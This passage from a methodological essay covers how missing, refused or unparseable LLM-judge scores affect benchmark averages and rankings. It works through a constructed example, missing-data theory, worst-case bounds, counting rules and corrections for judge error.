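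Gemma failed mostly on the longer prompts. Of its 137 missing scores, 107 were for correctness and completeness, the only two metrics whose prompts include a reference answer and are therefore longer. There is little sign that the choice of subject model affected how often correctness scores were missing. For each subject's fully trained version, 11 of 200 answers lacked a correctness score from at least one judge.

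The Qwen judge's failures look different, since 19 of its 25 missing scores for instruction following were for the Qwen subject. If failures were independent and equally likely for either subject, the Qwen subject would have 19 or more of the 25 less than 1% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because this metric stands out only for having the most judge failures.

The study doesn't identify the cause of the 19 missing scores. Thirty-five Qwen answers hit the token limit, nearly all after trailing off into repeated, unrelated or invented text, but the Qwen judge scored all of them on every metric, so they can't explain the missing scores. The judge and subject shared a model family, which clearly wasn't enough to prevent the failures.

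The researchers also resubmitted the failed items to the local judges, and the same scores were missing. They concluded that the judges had trouble with those particular responses and had not simply skipped them. The reruns do make a passing fault, such as a dropped connection, unlikely, but they can't show much else. The judges ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model always choose its most probable next token, so the same request should usually produce the same reply, whatever caused the failure. In *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests what models know about cultural norms, asking again also recovered none of the responses that the parsers had failed to read.

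### A constructed case

The example below uses invented numbers to follow two subjects' answers through each step of scoring, in a case where one subject loses nearly all of its answers. None of these studies reports such a case.

A judge receives 200 answers from subject A and 200 from subject B, to the same questions. It returns 194 valid scores for A (97%) and 18 for B (9%). The logs for B show that 180 answers reached the judge intact, 90 of those received a verdict, and the parser could read 18 of the verdicts:

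$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.09$$

| Step | Answers at the start | Answers left | Share kept | Valid scores if only this step worked perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer reaches the judge intact | 200 | 180 | 90% | 20 |
| The judge gives a verdict | 180 | 90 | 50% | 36 |
| The parser reads the verdict | 90 | 18 | 20% | 90 |

The last column assumes that answers recovered by repairing a step would pass the remaining steps at the same rate as the answers that already got through it. The judge's step loses the most answers, 90 against 72 for the parser, but repairing it alone would raise the number of valid scores only from 18 to 36. Repairing the parser's step alone would raise it to 90. An evaluator who repaired the first two steps perfectly would still have only 40 valid scores, and might conclude that neither repair had worked.

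Subject A lost six answers in total, so no step lost more than six of A's answers. The explanation must therefore involve B's answers or the software that collected them.

It helps to rerun B's failed answers before changing anything, because some may succeed the second time, even at temperature 0. MedVision found that its reader's output varied between runs on identical hardware, and traced this to tiny numerical differences in the software that runs the model. If 15 of the failed answers receive a score when nothing has changed, then 17 receiving a score after a change is little evidence that the change helped. After that, each test should change one thing, because an evaluator who switches the judge and doubles the token limit together won't know which of the two helped.

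The first answers to check are the 20 that did not reach the judge intact, by comparing the subject's saved output with the text in the judge's prompt. If the saved output is complete but the prompt contains a blank, the evaluation software probably read the wrong field. Putting the saved answer into the prompt and changing nothing else would test this. If the saved output stops mid-sentence at the subject's token limit, the test is to raise that limit and generate those answers again. But truncation alone is a weak explanation for a missing score. In DeShong and colleagues' study, four of the five judges scored all 35 truncated answers on every metric, and Gemma missed only three on correctness and five on completeness.

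The 90 answers that arrived but received no verdict probably went unscored for more than one reason. Bellibatlu and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet on medical passages show why it is worth separating the reasons. Counting the judge's refusals as malformed output would have given a format-error rate of 41.7%. The actual rate was 22.4% among the calls it did not refuse.

If the logs show that the judge refused most of B's 90 answers, the test is to send the same prompts to a different judge, which can be from the same model family. On the prompts that Sonnet refused about a quarter of the time, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that Claude Opus refused 5.1% and Claude Haiku none. The question itself might also cause a refusal, as with the two Portuguese safety questions, but the judge had no such trouble with A's answers to the questions B answered, so something in B's answers must have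 caused the refusals.

If the replies without a verdict all stop at the judge's token limit, raising the limit would test whether it is the cause. The limit may be tighter than it looks if it also covers internal reasoning. In the pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, any reasoning and the reply shared 4,096 tokens, and the verdict came last, so it was missing whenever the two together ran over. If the judge's replies about B get longer under a higher limit and still contain no verdict, the judge may be continuing B's answer instead of grading it. Repeating the grading instructions after the answer would test that.

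That leaves the 72 verdicts that the parser couldn't read. The first test needs only the saved replies and a more tolerant parser. *ScopeBench* does this before querying any model again. If most of the 72 become readable, the problem was punctuation or formatting. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a missing opening quotation mark made about a third of Qwen3.7-Max's outputs in one batch malformed JSON, while the other five judges made almost no such errors.

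If the replies contain phrases such as "fairly good" instead, a more tolerant parser could not reliably convert them to scores. The test is then to force the judge's replies into a fixed structure that allows only a permitted score. With the same fix, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid in the later runs of *Pinned and Still Unstable*.

Neither of these tests explains why the parser could read the verdicts on A's answers. Something about B's answers must have changed the form of the judge's replies. For example, B may put every answer inside a code fence, which may lead the judge to put its JSON inside one too. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* makes this at least plausible, since its judge used fences far more often under one criterion than under the other. One can test this by removing the fences from B's answers, leaving the words unchanged, and scoring them again. If the parser can then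 read nearly all the verdicts, B's formatting was the cause.

An evaluator who still suspects a mismatch between families could replace the judge with one from B's family, keeping the prompt, limits and parser the same. A low valid-rate with the new judge would count against that explanation. A high one would be harder to interpret, since the new judge may also refuse less often, write shorter replies or be better at producing JSON. The evaluator could also run the new judge on A's answers. If its valid-rate is high for both subjects, it is probably just a more reliable judge.

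## What can be concluded from the scores that remain?

Evaluators sometimes have only a finished results file and can't repair the judge and run it again. In the constructed case, the judge scored 194 of subject A's 200 answers but only 18 of subject B's. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, and that A's valid scores average 0.70 and B's average 0.80. A leaderboard that ranks by average would put B first, based on about one in eleven of B's answers.

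Whether B belongs there depends on 182 answers that have no score. Statisticians have long dealt with this kind of problem, mostly in surveys that people don't return and medical trials that patients leave early.

### Three kinds of missing score

In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when a researcher can safely ignore why data are missing. Textbooks now distinguish three cases with confusingly similar names.

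Scores are "missing completely at random" if the chance of losing one doesn't depend on the answer or its score. A dropped network connection is the usual example, and running out of money is another. Bellibatlu and colleagues used up their account balance while two Claude judges were comparing pairs of chatbot replies, so one judge stopped after 44 of 260 comparisons and the other after 170. If the comparisons came in random order, the finished ones are a random sample of the full set, and their average is a fair but less precise estimate for all 260.

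Scores are "missing at random" if, among answers with the same recorded features, such as length, the chance of losing a score doesn't depend on what the score would have been. Suppose a judge often fails on long answers. A subject writes 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and the judge scores 90 of the short ones, averaging 0.9, and 10 of the long ones, averaging 0.5. The plain average of the valid scores is 0.86. Weighting each group's average by its share of all the answers, here one half, gives 0.70, which is the right figure if the scored answers are typical of their group.

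Scores are "missing not at random" if the chance of losing one depends on what it would have been, even among answers with the same recorded features. If a judge rates safety but declines to assess the most dangerous answers, the lowest scores are missing and the average of the rest is too high. Weighting by length or topic won't fully correct that average.

Judge refusals can belong to either of the last two cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that the verdicts their judges refused to give on medical passages "are not missing at random", because sensitive topics are the most likely to go unscored. Weighting by topic can still work if refusals depend only on the topic and the evaluator has recorded it, but not if they depend on how explicit a particular answer is.

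An evaluator can often rule out the first case by comparing the answers that have scores with those that don't. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, the 30 unparsed outputs came from only three questions, which would almost never happen by chance. Weighting by question can't correct for the missing scores, because two of those three questions have no scores at all.

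That study is unusual because the correct total for every answer, scored or not, was known in advance. Each answer was constructed as a mixture of claims from a ten-item checklist. The average was 5.45 claims over all 210 answers and 5.51 over the 180 with scores. The 30 answers without scores were therefore slightly worse, averaging about 5.1, but leaving them out raised the overall average by only 0.06.

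Most evaluators have no such answer key. Without one, they can't tell from the results file whether the second or the third case applies, because the scores that would distinguish them are missing.

### How far off could the average be?

It is possible to say something without knowing why the scores are missing. Let $v$ be the valid-rate and $m$ the mean of the valid scores. Let $u$ be the mean score that the unscored answers would have received from a judge that worked on all of them. The mean over all the answers is then

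$$\mu = vm + (1-v)u$$

Nobody knows $u$, but on a scale from 0 to 1 it can't be less than 0 or more than 1. Substituting those extremes gives

$$vm \le \mu \le vm + (1-v)$$

The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind from the late 1980s onwards. The distance between the bounds is $1-v$, the share of answers without a score. On a scale from 1 to 10 the distance is nine times as large, so a valid-rate of 90% leaves the mean uncertain by 0.9 points.

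For subject A, the lower bound is $0.97 \times 0.70 = 0.679$ and the upper bound is $0.679 + 0.03 = 0.709$. For subject B, they are $0.09 \times 0.80 = 0.072$ and $0.072 + 0.91 = 0.982$. B could be anywhere from 0.637 worse than A to 0.303 better, so we can't tell from the scores alone which subject is better.

The formula also puts B ahead of A, whatever A's six missing scores are, if B's unscored answers would average more than 0.70. If they would average less than about 0.67, A is ahead. B's 18 valid scores average 0.80, so B keeps its lead only if its other 182 answers are nearly as good.

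When only a few scores are missing, they can change the overall result only slightly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, tested what happens when an AI agent's record of which memories are still current becomes corrupted. On one benchmark, they could not resolve two of 150 matched sets of answers. In the other 148, corruption lowered the share of correct answers by 40.5 percentage points. Whatever the results for the two missing sets, the drop across all 150 would be between 38.7 and 41.3 points.

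How high a valid-rate needs to be depends on the size of the difference an evaluator wants to detect. Suppose two subjects have the same valid-rate $v$ and their valid scores differ by $d$ on average. Their ranges stay apart only if $vd > 1-v$, which rearranges to

$$v > \frac{1}{1+d}$$

A gap of 0.10 therefore requires a valid-rate above 90.9%, and a gap of 0.02 requires one above 98.0%. Small gaps are common on leaderboards, so a valid-rate of 95% can be too low to rank adjacent models without further assumptions.

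### Why more questions don't help

The bounds apply only to the 200 answers that each subject gave. Evaluators usually want to know how a subject would do on other questions of the same kind, and a different set of 200 questions would give a somewhat different average. Papers normally report this sampling error as a 95% confidence interval.

The table below assumes that both subjects' valid scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. In the last row, the lower end of the interval assumes that all missing scores are 0, and the upper end assumes that they are all 1.

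| | Subject A | Subject B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the valid scores | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 95% interval, ignoring missing scores | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| Bounds for these 200 answers | 0.679 to 0.709 | 0.072 to 0.982 |
| Bounds with sampling error added | 0.65 to 0.73 | 0.04 to 0.99 |

The second row alone doesn't show that B is reliably better, even though the intervals don't overlap. They were calculated as if B's 18 scores were a random sample of B's answers, and that assumption is in doubt.

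A larger test would make the mistake more convincing. With 20,000 questions and the same valid-rates and averages, B's interval in the second row would shrink to about 0.79 to 0.81. The bounds would still run from 0.072 to 0.982. (All of these figures take the judge's valid scores at face value, and allowing for its errors would add further uncertainty.)

### What would narrow the range?

An evaluator can draw stronger conclusions by making assumptions about the unscored answers. For example, assuming that they are no better on average than the scored ones lowers B's upper bound from 0.982 to 0.80. This assumption is reasonable if the judge failed on answers that were garbled or off topic. It is a poor assumption if the judge refused to discuss detailed answers, or if its replies became unreadable whenever B used a code block, because those could be B's best answers. Reading twenty or thirty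 of the unscored answers will usually show which case is closer to the truth.

A milder assumption is that the unscored answers differ from the scored ones by at most $\delta$ on average. The full mean then lies within $(1-v)\delta$ of $m$, as long as that stays inside the bounds. If $\delta$ is 0.1, B's mean is between 0.709 and 0.891 while A's is between 0.697 and 0.703, so B ranks first. If $\delta$ is 0.2, B's range is 0.618 to 0.982 and the order is again uncertain. Stating $\delta$ makes a hidden assumption explicit, so readers can debate it. Anyone who ranks B first is assuming that its 182 unscored answers are, on average, no more than about 0.1 worse than the 18 scored ones.

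Weighting by length, topic or question relies on the "missing at random" assumption that the scored answers in each group resemble the unscored ones. Testing that assumption requires new evidence. The evaluator can check whether each group has enough valid scores to represent it, but B's 18 scores would leave only a handful in each.

The most direct evidence comes from scoring some of the failures another way. Suppose human graders mark 40 of B's 182 unscored answers, chosen at random, and give them an average of 0.60. The estimate for all 200 answers is

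$$0.072 + 0.91 \times 0.60 = 0.618$$

With the same standard deviation as before, the 95% interval is roughly 0.57 to 0.66. A's mean is at least 0.679, so forty human grades would be enough to rank A first on this set of questions.

If the graders pick answers that are easy to read, their sample will have the same kind of bias as the judge's scores. The graders may also be stricter or more lenient than the judge, so they should mark B's 18 scored answers as well, without seeing the judge's scores. If their average on those answers is far from the judge's 0.80, the two sets of scores aren't on the same scale and can't be combined without adjustment.

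### Failures by the subject

When the judge fails to score an answer, the answer's quality is unknown, so its score is missing data. Recording a zero would penalize the subject for the judge's failure. The score isn't missing when the subject itself fails to answer, because the evaluator knows what happened and the task's rules usually assign a zero.

Sorting the failures also narrows the bounds. In the constructed case, 20 of B's answers did not reach the judge intact. If it turned out that B had written nothing for those questions, all 20 would score zero. The number of unknown scores would then fall from 182 to 162, and B's upper bound would fall from 0.982 to 0.882.

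In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction when testing nine models on accounting tasks. A run scores zero on every criterion if the model submits nothing, submits an empty or malformed answer, or uses up its token budget without submitting. They exclude a run from every metric if the provider's service or the evaluation system breaks down.

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, give a zero for provider failures that persist after retries. On a leaderboard, this rule would lower the rank of a model whose provider was unreliable. It does less harm in their study because they compare each model with itself under different conditions. If the provider fails equally often in each condition, the zeros lower all of that model's scores and only slightly shrink the differences between them.

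Answers that hit a length limit are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues treat them as a measurement fault if the token budget was too small, and rerun them with a larger one. Benchek and colleagues count a run that exhausts its budget as the model's failure, but they tell the model at every step how many tokens remain and give it one more turn to submit when the tokens run out. A model that still submits nothing has failed at part of the task, but hitting a limit isn't obviously a failure if the model had no way of knowing about it.

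In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), the evaluator's settings probably contributed to a subject's failures. The study tested six models on safety questions, both directly and through scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times or give it tools. A configuration error limited the scaffolded runs to 1,024 tokens instead of the planned 2,048. Calls to Gemini 3 Pro through an intermediary, OpenRouter, were subject to that limit, and 3.0% of its multiple-choice answers were unreadable, compared with 0.6% through Google's own Vertex AI service.

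### Four ways to count an unscored answer

The simplest rule is to exclude unscored answers, which statisticians call complete-case analysis. It adds no invented scores, and it works well if few scores are missing or they are missing at random. It is misleading when some kinds of answers are more likely to go unscored than others, and B's average of 0.80 may well be misleading for this reason.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* shows how much the choice of rule can matter even when 86% of the outputs parse. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, decided which of ten checklist claims each answer contained, and an answer passed if it contained enough of them. Accuracy is the share of answers for which the judge's pass or fail decision was correct. The last column of this table gives the highest possible accuracy, which assumes that all 30 missing decisions would have been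 right.

| Claims needed to pass | Unparsed outputs excluded | Counted as rejections | Counted as wrong decisions | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.862 | 0.824 | 0.967 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.852 | 0.795 | 0.938 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.852 | 0.771 | 0.914 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.881 | 0.786 | 0.929 |

The last two columns are the worst-case bounds, and excluding the failures gives a figure close to the top of the range every time. Counting them as rejections gives a figure in between because some of the 30 answers deserved rejection (8 at a pass mark of four and 20 at a pass mark of seven). The pass mark with the highest accuracy is four if the evaluator excludes the failures, but seven if they count as rejections.

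Which column to use depends on the purpose. If a company's software blocks any answer that lacks a verdict, the rejection column describes how that software would perform. Someone who wants to know how well the judge assesses answers needs the first column of accuracies, along with the bounds.

A second rule counts every unscored answer as a failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is the same as reporting the lower bound. Its main advantage is that a subject can't raise its score by producing unreadable answers to questions that are hard for it. The rule makes sense when the subject caused the missing scores, but when the judge caused them, it gives B a score of 0.072, from which we can learn almost nothing about B.

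Gringras calculated the safety results under both rules, using terms from clinical trials. The "intention-to-treat" analysis keeps every question and counts unreadable answers as unsafe, while the "per-protocol" analysis leaves unreadable answers out. The results below are for multiple-choice questions, where a fixed rule extracted the subject's answer. ReAct is a scaffold that lets the model reason and use tools in a loop. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has the model answer each, and merges the results.

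| Model and scaffold | Unreadable answers, without and with scaffold | Change in safety, counted as unsafe | Change in safety, excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, ReAct | 1.0%, 3.4% | −1.6 points | +0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, map-reduce | 0.3%, 5.7% | −14.7 points | −10.7 points |
| GPT-5.2, map-reduce | 1.1%, 0.9% | −11.5 points | −11.7 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2, map-reduce | 3.2%, 1.1% | −23.1 points | −25.0 points |

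The ReAct scaffold made Gemini look less safe under one rule and safer under the other, because it also made more of Gemini's answers unreadable. For DeepSeek, ReAct reduced the number of unreadable answers, so excluding them made the harm look larger. GPT-5.2's rate of unreadable answers hardly changed, and neither did its result. Even a small overall failure rate can distort a comparison if the rate changes along with what is being studied.

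"Unsafe" is also an odd description of a multiple-choice answer that nobody can read. Gringras defends the rule on the grounds that an unreadable answer is a fault in a deployed system, but accepts that it may reveal little about how well aligned the model is. Reporting both figures lets readers choose the one that fits their question.

Gringras repeated the main analysis in 18 ways, combining the two rules for counting unreadable answers with three selections of benchmarks and three selections of models. Map-reduce lowered measured safety in all 18, multiplying the odds of a safe answer by between 0.51 and 0.73. The effect of ReAct was statistically significant in only 12. So the finding about map-reduce doesn't depend on how one counts unreadable answers, but a claim about ReAct needs more care.

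The third option is to retry, which replaces assumptions with actual scores and has few drawbacks when the fault is temporary, such as a dropped connection. When calls to the judge failed, Gringras ran the same judge again, recovered 996 scores and excluded the 5 answers that still had none. Because a provider can change a model between runs, Gringras also compared 10,870 old and new labels and found that 98.3% matched.

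Retries can introduce their own bias if the judge's replies vary. For example, a judge might call a borderline answer "safe" on some attempts but refuse to discuss it whenever its reasoning turns to the danger. A program that retries until it gets a score will then always record "safe". Retrying the subject, unlike retrying the judge, also replaces the answer being scored. A subject that writes something readable 60% of the time will do so at least once in three independent attempts 94% of the time, an advantage it wouldn't have with a user who asks once.

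The fourth option is to report unscored answers as a separate outcome, alongside passes and fails. This requires no assumption about them, and it suits cases where a refusal is interesting in itself. But it doesn't produce a ranking, and readers who want one will probably compare the averages of the valid scores, which amounts to excluding the unscored answers.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measure how often a judge gives the same verdict when its instructions are reworded, and they treat malformed replies and refusals differently. They count a malformed reply as a disagreement because the judge did finish a reply. They exclude refusals because a judge that refuses has reached no verdict to compare. They decided against treating refusal as a verdict of its own, since a judge that refused everything would then be perfectly consistent. They also report how often rewording the instructions changed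 whether the judge refused.

They acknowledge a drawback of their rule for malformed replies. When Claude Sonnet compared medical passages, 32.7% of its replies were malformed under one wording and 12.2% under the other. Many of the "disagreements" were therefore differences in how readable the replies were, not necessarily in the judge's opinion of the passages. They left this result out of their conclusions about which tasks and judges were most sensitive to wording.

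### Comparing subjects on the same questions

If two subjects are missing scores on different questions, they have effectively taken different tests. An evaluator can correct for this by comparing them only on the questions for which both have a valid score, known as their common support.

For A and B, that is at most 18 questions. Suppose A has a valid score for all of them and averages 0.85. B averages 0.80 on the same questions, so A is now ahead. The original comparison put B first only because B's valid scores came from easy questions.

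Comparing the models only on these 18 questions removes differences in question difficulty, but B's answers are still a selected group. If the judge can score B only when B writes a short, clear answer, then the 18 answers are among B's best, while A's answers to the same questions are a mixture of better and worse ones. The comparison still favours B, by an amount that can't be determined from the scores. It also covers only questions on which B's answer could be scored, and these may not be representative of the whole test.

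Bellibatlu and colleagues compared three Claude judges, one of which had refused about a quarter of its calls on the medical passages. All three had answered under both wordings for 187 of the 250 items. Restricting the analysis to those items changed each judge's result by less than 0.01, so the judges did not differ because they had answered different questions.

They did not take that as proof that the refusals were harmless. A rewording can itself cause a refusal, so the change they were studying partly determines which items remain. They therefore calculated worst-case bounds for the judge with the most refusals, and found that its agreement rate could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746. The same problem arises when comparing subjects, because a subject's writing helps determine which of its answers receive a score.

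Common support shrinks quickly as subjects are added. If ten subjects each had a valid-rate of 90% and failures were independent, only 35% of the questions would have a valid score for all ten. Including one subject like B would cut that share to 9% or less. Comparing two subjects at a time avoids this. Benchek and colleagues compare each pair of models on the tasks with complete runs for both, which leaves between 156 and 160 of their 160 tasks. Four missing tasks could change the average difference between two models by at most about 2.5 percentage points, which is less than the 3.8 points between the models in first and second place.

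### What a paper should report

A paper should report at least how many answers were submitted and how many received valid scores, for each combination of subject, judge and task. If there were retries, it should give the number of valid scores after both the first and final attempts.

Readers also need to know why scores are missing, so a report should at least separate failures by the subject, refusals by the judge, malformed replies and technical faults. It should also make the raw replies available. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* released its scores but not the 30 replies that failed to parse, so other researchers can't tell whether truncation, formatting or refusal caused the failures. The paper does disclose that its author dropped a model from an earlier pilot after it refused 17 of 40 calls. Dropping a judge or subject entirely may be the most serious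 form of missing data, and readers can easily overlook it.

Researchers should choose a counting rule before they see the results, since a later choice can favour the result they hoped for. They should then show whether the main finding holds under a different rule. Liu and colleagues count final failures as zeros in their main analysis and exclude them in a second one. If the finding changes with the rule, researchers should say so in the abstract or leave the claim out of it.

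Each average needs worst-case bounds and a separate interval for sampling error, which should treat answers to the same question as related. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* had 180 scored answers but only 13 questions, and it calculated its intervals by resampling whole questions. This makes the intervals wider, and they reflect the uncertainty more accurately.

When too few valid scores remain, it is better to report no average. Bellibatlu and colleagues set their minimum at 100 items. The two judges that stopped when the money ran out had 17 and 80 usable items, so the paper reports no sensitivity estimate for either on that task.

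A results table for the constructed case could look like this. It supports a claim about A's average but gives no basis for ranking B. The breakdown of A's six failures is invented, like the rest of the example.

| | Subject A | Subject B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers submitted | 200 | 200 |
| Answer did not reach the judge intact | 1 | 20 |
| Judge gave no verdict | 2 | 90 |
| Parser could not read the verdict | 3 | 72 |
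| Valid scores, first attempt | 194 | 18 |
| Mean of the valid scores | 0.70 | Too few to report |
| Worst-case bounds | 0.679 to 0.709 | 0.072 to 0.982 |
| Mean on the 18 questions with valid scores for both | 0.85 | 0.80 |

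## Does a high valid-rate show that the judge is accurate?

Subject A's bounds are narrow because the judge scored 194 of the subject's 200 answers, but they are calculated as if all 194 scores were right. A judge that gave every answer full marks would have a valid-rate of 100%, even if many of the answers were wrong.

Some judges have come close to doing that. In an informal test of ten small open models, the newest from July 2024, each model judged the same 600 answers to harmful and harmless requests. It had to reply 1 if an answer was competent and complete, and 0 otherwise. A person had already marked the answers and found 57% of them acceptable. Seven of the judges gave a verdict on more than 98% of the answers, but were right about only 57% to 59% of them.

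A judge that always replied 1 would also have been right 57% of the time, and most of these judges replied 1 almost every time. Ghost 7B, which had written the answers, approved 590 of them and rejected 3, although 258 were unacceptable.

Llama 3.1 8B gave no verdict on 45% of the answers, but 66% of the verdicts it did give were correct, the highest share among the ten judges. The answers it judged may have been easier. Still, anyone choosing by valid-rate would have rejected it in favor of a judge that approved almost everything.

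### Programs that could not run

Readable verdicts can also hide a collapse in the quality of a subject's answers. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, repeated an earlier evaluation of three versions of Qwen-2.5-7B on 421 programming problems: the ordinary model, one trained further with rewards for passing tests, and one trained further with rewards for a strong judge's approval. The evaluation's judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, read each program without running it and replied 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. When Fetanat resubmitted 1,280 of the ordinary model's answers, every reply was a valid 0 or 1.

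The share of the judge-trained model's programs that were invalid, meaning that they were empty or that Python could not parse them, rose from 0.42% in the first run to 66.90% in the second. Nearly all the failures in the second run came from a surplus or mismatched closing bracket. Yet the judge's score for this model fell only from 96.67% to 93.95%. The test-trained model failed in much the same way, while the ordinary model's invalid rate stayed at 0.4%. The cause is unknown, partly because records of the original model files and settings are incomplete.

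Part of the explanation is that the judge often approved broken code. It approved 60.56% of the invalid programs from the judge-trained model and 83.35% of the valid ones. Fetanat also tested this directly by adding one extra bracket to almost all of 13,472 programs from the ordinary model. The judge approved 84.1% of the affected programs before the change and 60.2% after it.

The rest of the explanation is the way the evaluation counted success. The score was Pass@32, the estimated share of problems for which at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. If a judge approves each attempt at a problem with probability $a$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one approval in $k$ attempts is

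$$1 - (1-a)^k$$

Suppose a subject cannot solve a problem, and the judge wrongly approves 5% of its attempts. The subject then gets credit for the problem 5% of the time with one attempt, 81% of the time with 32, and 99.9% of the time with 128. Extra attempts can therefore raise a subject's score through the judge's mistakes as well as through right answers.

The table shows how this affected the comparison between the ordinary model and the damaged, judge-trained one. All figures come from the same set of answers in the second run.

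| Attempts per problem | Judge, ordinary model | Judge, damaged model | Tests, ordinary model | Tests, damaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.12% | 68.10% | 33.74% | 11.42% |
| 32 | 96.10% | 93.95% | 42.88% | 24.73% |
| 128 | 97.15% | 96.44% | 44.18% | 28.27% |

With one attempt, the judge scored the two models 16 points apart, so its scores reflected some of the damage. With 128 attempts, the gap was 0.7 points and could easily have been due to chance. Running the programs still showed a gap of 15.9 points.

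The test scores are probably too low because many of the problems don't give the function name that the tests call, so a correct program can fail. When Fetanat supplied the names in a separate run, the ordinary model's score on those problems with 128 attempts rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. The judge's errors therefore don't explain the whole gap between its scores and the test scores. But the judge is certainly wrong when it approves invalid programs, because Python can't run code that it can't parse.

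The judge also approved 48% of the ordinary model's invalid programs. But only 216 of that model's 53,888 answers were invalid programs, so these mistakes added just 0.19 points to its score with one attempt. The same kind of mistake added 40.5 points to the damaged model's score. An evaluator who had checked the judge only on the ordinary model's answers would have had little reason to doubt it.

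### When the judge's errors differ between subjects

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a judge that gives pass or fail verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of truly good answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of truly bad answers that it fails. If a subject is right with probability $\theta$, the share of its answers that the judge passes is

$$p = \theta \times \text{Se} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{Sp})$$

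where $\text{Se}$ is the sensitivity and $\text{Sp}$ the specificity. The first term counts right answers that the judge passes, and the second counts wrong answers that get through.

Suppose subjects C and D are each right 60% of the time, and the judge returns a valid verdict on every answer. Its specificity is 0.9 for both. Its sensitivity is 0.9 for C but only 0.7 for D, perhaps because D writes so tersely that the judge sometimes takes a correct answer for an incomplete one. The judge passes

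$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

of C's answers and

$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.46$$

of D's. It reports a 12-point gap between two equally good subjects. With 1,000 answers from each, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 8 to 16 points, so the result would look secure.

If the sensitivity had been 0.7 for both subjects, both would have scored 46%. That is too low, but the comparison would have been fair.

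### Correcting for the judge's errors

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Solving the formula for $\theta$ gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

The denominator is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often. In the example, $J$ is 0.8 for C and 0.6 for D, and the correction recovers the truth for both:

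$$\hat\theta_C = \frac{0.58 - 0.1}{0.8} = 0.60 \qquad \hat\theta_D = \frac{0.46 - 0.1}{0.6} = 0.60$$

The sensitivity and specificity must be measured on a calibration set, a sample of answers whose correctness is already known, usually from human labels. Labels are expensive, and measuring the judge once, on one subject's answers, and reusing the result for every other subject reduces the number needed. This works if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right, and not on which model wrote it or how it is written.

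Correcting both subjects' scores with one subject's error rates doesn't work here, because it widens the false gap. With C's error rates, D's corrected score is $0.36/0.8 = 0.45$, and the gap grows from 12 points to 15. With D's error rates, C's corrected score is $0.48/0.6 = 0.80$, and the gap grows to 20 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains why this happens. When two subjects share a calibration, the specificity terms cancel, and the corrected gap is the judge's gap divided by $J$. Since $J$ is less than 1 for any imperfect judge, a shared correction always widens the gap. This is right if the judge makes the same errors on both subjects, because those errors shrink a real difference. But the correction also widens a gap that exists only because the judge's errors differ between the subjects.

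The formula for the resulting bias, written for a subject D corrected with C's error rates, is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta_D\,(J_D - J_C) - (\text{Sp}_D - \text{Sp}_C)}{J_C}$$

In the example, the expression gives $0.6 \times (-0.2)/0.8 = -0.15$, which is how far D's score fell below 0.60. Because the expression divides by $J_C$, the same mismatch lowers the score more when the judge is poor.

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as subjects. The judge saw each subject's reasoning without the final answer letter and had to say whether it led to the correct answer. A fixed reply format allowed only "Yes" or "No". The shared correction used error rates measured on Qwen's answers to a third of the questions. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

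| Questions | True lead | Judge's raw verdicts | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |

In all four topics, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw verdicts, both with the first judge and with a second, Gemma 4 31B.

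Biology was the worst case. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so it ranked the better subject second. The shared correction then nearly tripled the gap, and its 95% interval, from −49.3 to −19.4, would have made the wrong ranking look beyond doubt. (Some of these errors may be fair verdicts, since a subject can reach the right letter through bad reasoning.)

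Using separate error rates for each subject removed the false confidence, but the resulting estimates were almost uninformative. The interval for Gemma's lead in biology ran from −63.5 to +52.8 because the judge's $J$ for Gemma was only 0.09, and dividing by a number that close to zero magnifies sampling errors.

The last column of the table uses a different method, PPI++, with the same total number of labels. It starts from the share of correct answers in a subject's own labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust that share:

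$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{cal}})$$

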